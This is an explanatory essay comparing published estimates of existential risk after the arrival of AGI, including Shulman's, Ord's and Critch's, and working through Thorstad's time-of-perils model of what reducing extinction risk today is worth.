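The value of surviving this century depends partly on how dangerous later centuries would be. Few people have published numerical estimates of the risk that would remain after AGI, and those estimates measure different things.

### The published numbers

Shulman's estimate is the most explicit. In 2022 he gave humanity a more than 50% chance of reaching a robust state, in which the rate of extinction or existential catastrophe is close to zero. He estimated the risk in that state at about 1 in 1 million per century, or 1 in 100 million a year. Together, these estimates give humanity at least a 49% chance of lasting another million years.

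The first figure is Shulman's judgement, based on his seven reasons for expecting safety, and the second rests on his comparison with meeting aliens. Published estimates of how far away aliens might be suggest roughly the second rate, but AGI could not remove that danger. By choosing a total of that size, Shulman assumed that weapons, war and hostile AI would add little to the risk from aliens. His critics doubt this, and one of them guessed a risk of 1–5% per century from hostile AI alone.

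Shulman believed that Ord agreed with him about the 50%, and Ord's numbers fit this. In *The Precipice*, Ord guesses that humanity has about a one in two chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and eventually fulfilling its potential, and a five in six chance of getting through this century. If both are right, the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all later centuries must be at least 0.5 ÷ (5/6), or 60%. Three more centuries as dangerous as this one would be enough to reduce that chance to 58%. Ord must therefore expect the risk to fall greatly, although he gives no yearly figure for the period after AGI and doesn't rely mainly on AI to reduce the risk.

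| Who | What the number measures | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman | Reaching a robust state | Over 50% | Judgement |
| Shulman | Catastrophe once in that state, leaving out the end of a simulation | 1 in 1 million per century (1 in 100 million a year) | Comparison with meeting aliens |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe at any time after this century, if humanity gets that far | At most 40% | Follows from two of his guesses |
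| Sepulveda-Jimenez | Unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years, in his "post-alignment" case | 1% (1 in 100,000 a year) | Model with assumed starting probabilities |
| Critch | Extinction after people gradually hand control to AGI | 50% | Judgement |

These estimates can't all be right. Critch's figure leaves at most a 50% chance of any better outcome, so it is incompatible with Shulman's "more than 50%". Sepulveda-Jimenez's estimate of the yearly risk is a thousand times Shulman's. If the risk stayed at that level, humanity would have a 0.005% chance of lasting a million years, compared with 99% at Shulman's rate.

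Estimates from 2025 and 2026 that look past AGI mostly concern one danger or one hypothetical economy. Stone's 2025 figure of 75% is the chance that self-copying machines *could* end a galactic civilisation, not that they would. Growiec and Prettner's survival times of 72 to 89 years apply to a world where AI makes the important decisions and nobody spends anything on safety. Neither is an estimate of the total yearly risk under aligned AGI.

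Most surveys cover too short a period to show whether the yearly risk of extinction would stay low after AGI. Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated the risk of extinction by 2100. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* cites two older estimates with the same end date. The astronomer Martin Rees gave a 50% chance that civilisation would collapse, and the median participant at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a 19% chance of human extinction. If the yearly risk were constant, these would be about 1 in 140 and 1 in 440 a year.

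A forecast of extinction risk by 2100 combines the risk before AGI, during the transition and in whatever time is left afterwards. Two people could give the same estimate even if one expected AGI in 2040 and the other in 2090. Forecasters could separate these risks by estimating the yearly risk a century after the first aligned AGI, assuming humanity survives that long.

Economists have sometimes needed a yearly extinction risk to decide how much weight to give future people. In the 2024 post *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Rendall cites the Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, which used 0.1%. That implies a 90% chance of surviving a century but only a 0.005% chance of surviving ten thousand years. Rendall objects that a constant rate would be appropriate only if people were sure of it, and that superintelligence may be a transition risk.

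### If the world is a simulation

Shulman's figure leaves out the danger that we live in a simulation and whoever runs it switches it off, because this danger undermines the argument for a safe state altogether. Bostrom has argued that if advanced civilisations run enough detailed simulations of their ancestors, most minds that seem to live in the twenty-first century are simulated. Aligned AI inside a simulation could presumably do nothing to prevent a shutdown, and settlements around other stars would vanish along with the Earth.

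Shulman called this a hole in his argument and thought it was a good reason not to claim that the future is 10⁵⁰ times as important as the present.

How much the risk of living in a simulation that could end lowers humanity's long-run chances depends on whether that danger is certain to exist. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the world is a simulation with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of ending, and a 90% chance that no such danger exists. Humanity then has a 90% chance of avoiding a shutdown for a million years. If the world were certainly a simulation, with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of ending, humanity would have practically no chance of lasting that long, even though the average risk in the first year is 1 in 10,000 in both cases. Someone replying to Shulman made this point, which implies that suspecting the world is a simulation need not make long-run survival unlikely unless the suspicion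 is very strong.

Nobody has a good way to estimate these numbers. It is also unclear whether the end of a simulation would count as extinction. If the simulators were descendants of the original humans, humanity would still exist, though everyone inside the simulation would be gone.

### Multiplying the premises

Another approach is to list everything that would have to be true and multiply the probabilities. Bernard collected eighteen premises for Rethink Priorities. Six concern the danger before aligned AI arrives, five concern the value of the future, and two concern morality. The other five, numbers 7 to 11, concern the risk after AGI: that aligned AI can deal with the other existential risks, that it eliminates the risk from misaligned AI, that it stays aligned indefinitely, that it never falls under malicious control, and that there are no unknown dangers.

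Bernard did not defend any probabilities of his own. In a footnote, he worked out what equal ones would imply if all eighteen premises were necessary and independent. With 50% credence in each, the chance that all are true is about 1 in 260,000, and with 75% it is 0.56%. (His result for 25% is about a hundred times too high. The correct figure is 1 in 69 billion.)

For the five premises about later risk alone, the same method gives the middle column of this table:

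| Credence in each of the five premises | Chance that all five are true | Chance that at least four are true |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 19% |
| 75% | 24% | 63% |
| 90% | 59% | 92% |

To reach Shulman's 50% by multiplying credences in the premises, someone would need at least 87% credence in every premise. That looks very demanding, but multiplying credences this way can be misleading.

Bernard points out that many of the premises are probably correlated. An AI that could deal with the other existential risks would also be more likely to be capable of stopping a hostile AI. Suppose there is an even chance that the world is favourable, where each premise has a 90% chance of being true, or unfavourable, where each has a 10% chance. Each premise then has a 50% chance overall. But because all five are likely in the favourable world, the chance that they are all true is about 30%, about ten times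 the result of multiplying their separate chances.

Some premises could also be false without making the future dangerous. A criminal who gained control of an obedient AI might want only money, or might be as hopelessly outnumbered as a hostile AI would be. An unknown danger might kill many people but leave survivors. The last column of the table shows how much difference it would make if the claim could still be true with any one premise false. Bernard adds that humanity might become safe without relying on AI, for example by settling space.

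He also warns that his calculation may commit the multiple-stage fallacy, which is splitting a claim into many steps, giving each a moderate probability on its own, and multiplying them into a tiny total. The probability of each step should assume that all the earlier steps turned out to be true. For example, someone who doubts that AI will stay aligned for long should be less doubtful after supposing that it has already held off every hostile AI.

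But multiplying can also give too high an answer. An AI powerful enough to end every other threat would be especially dangerous in the wrong hands, so evidence that AI will be that capable is also a reason to worry more about who controls it. The list may also be incomplete, since none of the five rules out a future in which the AI stays obedient while people lose their income, stop having children or replace themselves with something else.

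The premises also need a time limit before anyone can sensibly assign them probabilities. Someone could be 95% confident that AI would stay aligned for a thousand years but almost certain that it would not for a million.

### What later safety is worth today

The risk after AGI affects how much it matters to reduce the risk now. *High risk, low reward* shows why, starting from a model that Ord devised. Let every century of human existence have the same value, and let the risk of extinction be *r* in every century. The expected length of the future is then

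(1 − *r*) / *r* centuries

This is 4 centuries if *r* is 20% (about 1 in 450 a year) and 999 centuries if *r* is 0.1% (1 in 100,000 a year).

Suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, without changing any later risk. Humanity's chance of surviving this century rises by 2 percentage points, and survival brings an average of five centuries, this one and four more. The gain is 0.02 × 5, or a tenth of a century. If the risk were 2% in every century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would add only 0.2 percentage points to the chance of survival, but the future it saved would be ten times as long, so the gain would still be a tenth of a century. In this model the gain is the same at any level of risk, because a higher risk leaves more to remove but shortens the future by the same factor.

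The result surprised many people who believe both that the risk is very high and that reducing it is overwhelmingly important. Thorstad argues that the first belief tends to undermine the second. He tried several changes to the model to see what would rescue them:

- If the value of each century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half a century like the present one when the risk is 20%, and 50 centuries when it is 0.2%.
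- If value grows with the cube of time, as it might if settlers spread through space in every direction, the gain is about 60 centuries at 20% and 75 million at 0.2%.
- If the cut of a tenth applies to every future century as well as this one, with no growth in value, the gain at 20% is still only about half a century.

The most promising change is to assume a time of perils. Let the risk be *r* for *N* centuries, including this one, and a much lower *s* in every century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth

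*f* × [1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × (1 − *s*)/*s*

centuries. The first part is the gain during the dangerous period, which is always less than one century. The second is the extra chance of getting through that period, multiplied by the expected length of the safe future.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% this century and 20% the next. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of surviving it from 80% to 82%. Humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving the second century, so the chance of surviving both rises by 1.6 percentage points. If the risk then falls to 0.1% per century, humanity would last another 999 centuries on average, so the cut adds about 16 centuries to its expected future.

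| Risk per century after the dangerous period | Yearly risk | Gain if the danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 1 million | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 16,000 | 8,200 | 2,700 | 290 |

(Gains are in centuries of life. The first three rows are Thorstad's, although a passage in the draft of his paper wrongly pairs 160 with a later risk of 0.1%. The last row puts Shulman's figure into the same formula.)

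The gain from reducing extinction risk now depends on the dangerous period being short as well as on the later risk being low. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first has good reason to spend a lot on staying alive. The second will almost certainly die whatever he does, so he might as well enjoy the time he has.

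If aligned AGI arrived soon and made humanity as safe as Shulman expects, preventing extinction this century would be thousands of times as valuable as it would be if the later risk were 1% per century. But even 1% per century would be a large improvement on 20%, so people who agree that AGI would make the world much safer could still disagree by a factor of thousands about the value of preventing extinction now.

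In the model, with two dangerous centuries followed by a very safe future, cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the expected length of the future by about 2.5%. Halving the risk in all the safe centuries would double it. Designing treaties and AI guards that last could thus be far more valuable than a modest improvement in safety today, if anyone alive now can influence risk that far ahead. Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today will still be reducing risk millions of years from now.

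Some spending on safety can be justified without any of this. Cutting a 20% risk of extinction to 18% would save, on average, 160 million of the people now alive. Thorstad accepts that saving present lives may be enough to justify some of this work. Bernard thinks that over the next few generations such work may be roughly as cost-effective as work on global health or farm animal welfare.

### What Thorstad has said about AI

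Thorstad finds the arguments from wisdom, wealth and space settlement too weak. He leaves aside the argument that AI will end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage every risk, saying that it raises too many conceptual and empirical questions for one paper.

An earlier version appeared on the EA Forum in 2022 as *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. When readers brought up AI, Thorstad replied that his conclusions made it more important to be right about AI. If the other arguments fail, the case for putting existential risk first may depend mostly on beliefs about AI.

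Thorstad has since challenged one of those beliefs, that AI will improve itself until it quickly becomes orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a peer-reviewed paper, he argues that this idea rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth. In an October 2025 interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he explained that the hypothesis requires growth that keeps accelerating, not just steady progress towards human-level AI. He acknowledged that other researchers had built models that support the opposite conclusion.

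If Thorstad is right, a vastly superhuman AI is unlikely to end all other dangers soon. But this answers Shulman only indirectly, because AI police of roughly human ability could be very effective if there were trillions of them, and copying an AI does not require making it more intelligent. Thorstad also told the interviewer that he started work on the subject around 2021, so much of his argument predates the progress made since.

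His *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* deals with a related confusion. According to *Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, an EA Forum post, the first mistake concerns cumulative risk, and the paper broadly assumes that there is no time of perils. Cumulative risk is the total over a long period, not the risk in one century. Even a tiny chance of surviving that long may assume that humanity becomes extremely safe. For humanity to have a 1 in 1 million chance of surviving a billion years at a constant risk, that risk could be no higher than about 1 in 720,000 per century, or 1 in 72 million a year.

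### Whether a small chance of lasting safety is enough

The usual reply to Thorstad is that a safe future can dominate the expected value calculation even if nobody is confident it will happen. When people are unsure which of several constant extinction rates is correct, the lowest contributes most of the expected length of the future. The safest scenario likewise contributes most of the expected value of reducing risk now. Suppose the risk is 20% per century, and it either falls to Shulman's 1 in 1 million per century after two centuries or stays at 20% forever. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, adds an expected 16,000 centuries in the first case and a tenth of a century in the second.

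| Credence that lasting safety will follow | Average gain, in centuries |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8,000 |
| 10% | 1,600 |
| 1% | 160 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.26 |
| None | 0.1 |

With 1% credence in lasting safety, nearly all of the average still comes from the safe case. With 1 in 100,000, the safe case adds little more than the dangerous one. Larger populations could change that. A commenter on the 2022 post suggested that a civilisation using much of the Sun's energy might make each century more than a billion times as valuable as the present one. Even a 1 in 1 million credence in lasting safety would then be worth millions of centuries like this one.

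Thorstad accepted that a small credence in a strong version of the claim can have this effect under many assumptions. But he pointed out that the form of the safe period matters. The risk might fall but rise again from time to time. If it is normally 1 in 1 million per century, but one century in a hundred is as dangerous as the present one, with a 20% risk, then the average risk is about 0.2% per century, or 1 in 50,000 a year. The gain then falls from 16,000 centuries to 8. Preventing the dangerous centuries would therefore do far more for long-term survival than further reducing the risk in the safe ones.

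Thorstad also thinks that several moderate doubts can add up. If someone believes that the best work for the distant future is 10¹⁵ times as valuable as the best work for people today, a 1 in 100,000 credence in lasting safety reduces that factor only to 10¹⁰. Doubts about whether the future will be good, or about whether morality requires people to maximise value, might each reduce it by further factors of ten. Thorstad told Into AI Safety that he is planning a book, *Beyond Longtermism*, that combines many such challenges instead of relying on a single decisive one.

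Writers disagree about how low the credence in lasting safety should be. Thorstad argued that it is strange for a quantity to rise sharply, fall almost to nothing and then stay there forever. Without a specific argument for such a path, he would give it a probability of less than 1 in 1 million. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* replied that the rise is most of what makes this path surprising. Humanity's long history shows that the risk used to be low, so anyone who thinks it is high now has already accepted something unusual. The risk must then either stay high or fall, and few known dangers stay as high as one in five for many periods in a row. People with a serious infection, for example, usually die or recover.

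Another participant objected that the risk might swing up and down, wander at random or keep rising with technology. The first admitted to having overlooked the swings, but still didn't think such general considerations could justify odds of 100,000 to 1 against lasting safety. The second thought the exercise was of limited use, because the danger comes from technology and nobody can predict how the danger will change without looking at the technology. That seems right, because the reasons to expect or doubt that AI will reduce particular risks are much better evidence than general arguments about the shape of the risk curve.

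Another worry is that this reasoning lets very small probabilities decide everything. Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if it always prefers a tiny chance of a large enough prize to any certain benefit. Under such a rule, a government might abandon a programme sure to save a million lives for a 1 in a trillion chance of making humanity safe for a billion years. Rethink Priorities argues that people who rely solely on its strong version of the time of perils would have to base their decisions on probabilities below 1%, and perhaps accept a fanatical rule. Rules that give extra weight to avoiding risk, or less weight to very small probabilities, could lead to a different choice.

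Shulman can reasonably answer that his credence in lasting safety is over 50%, which is not a tiny probability. The charge of relying on a tiny probability is much stronger against someone who gives lasting safety a 1 in 1 million chance and still bases their conclusion on it.

But even if lasting safety is likely, an individual's chance of saving humanity may be tiny. If a donor's gift lowered this century's risk by one part in a billion, the chance that it would save humanity would be far below 1%, whatever happened after AGI. A group of governments that could lower the risk by a tenth would not face such a tiny probability.
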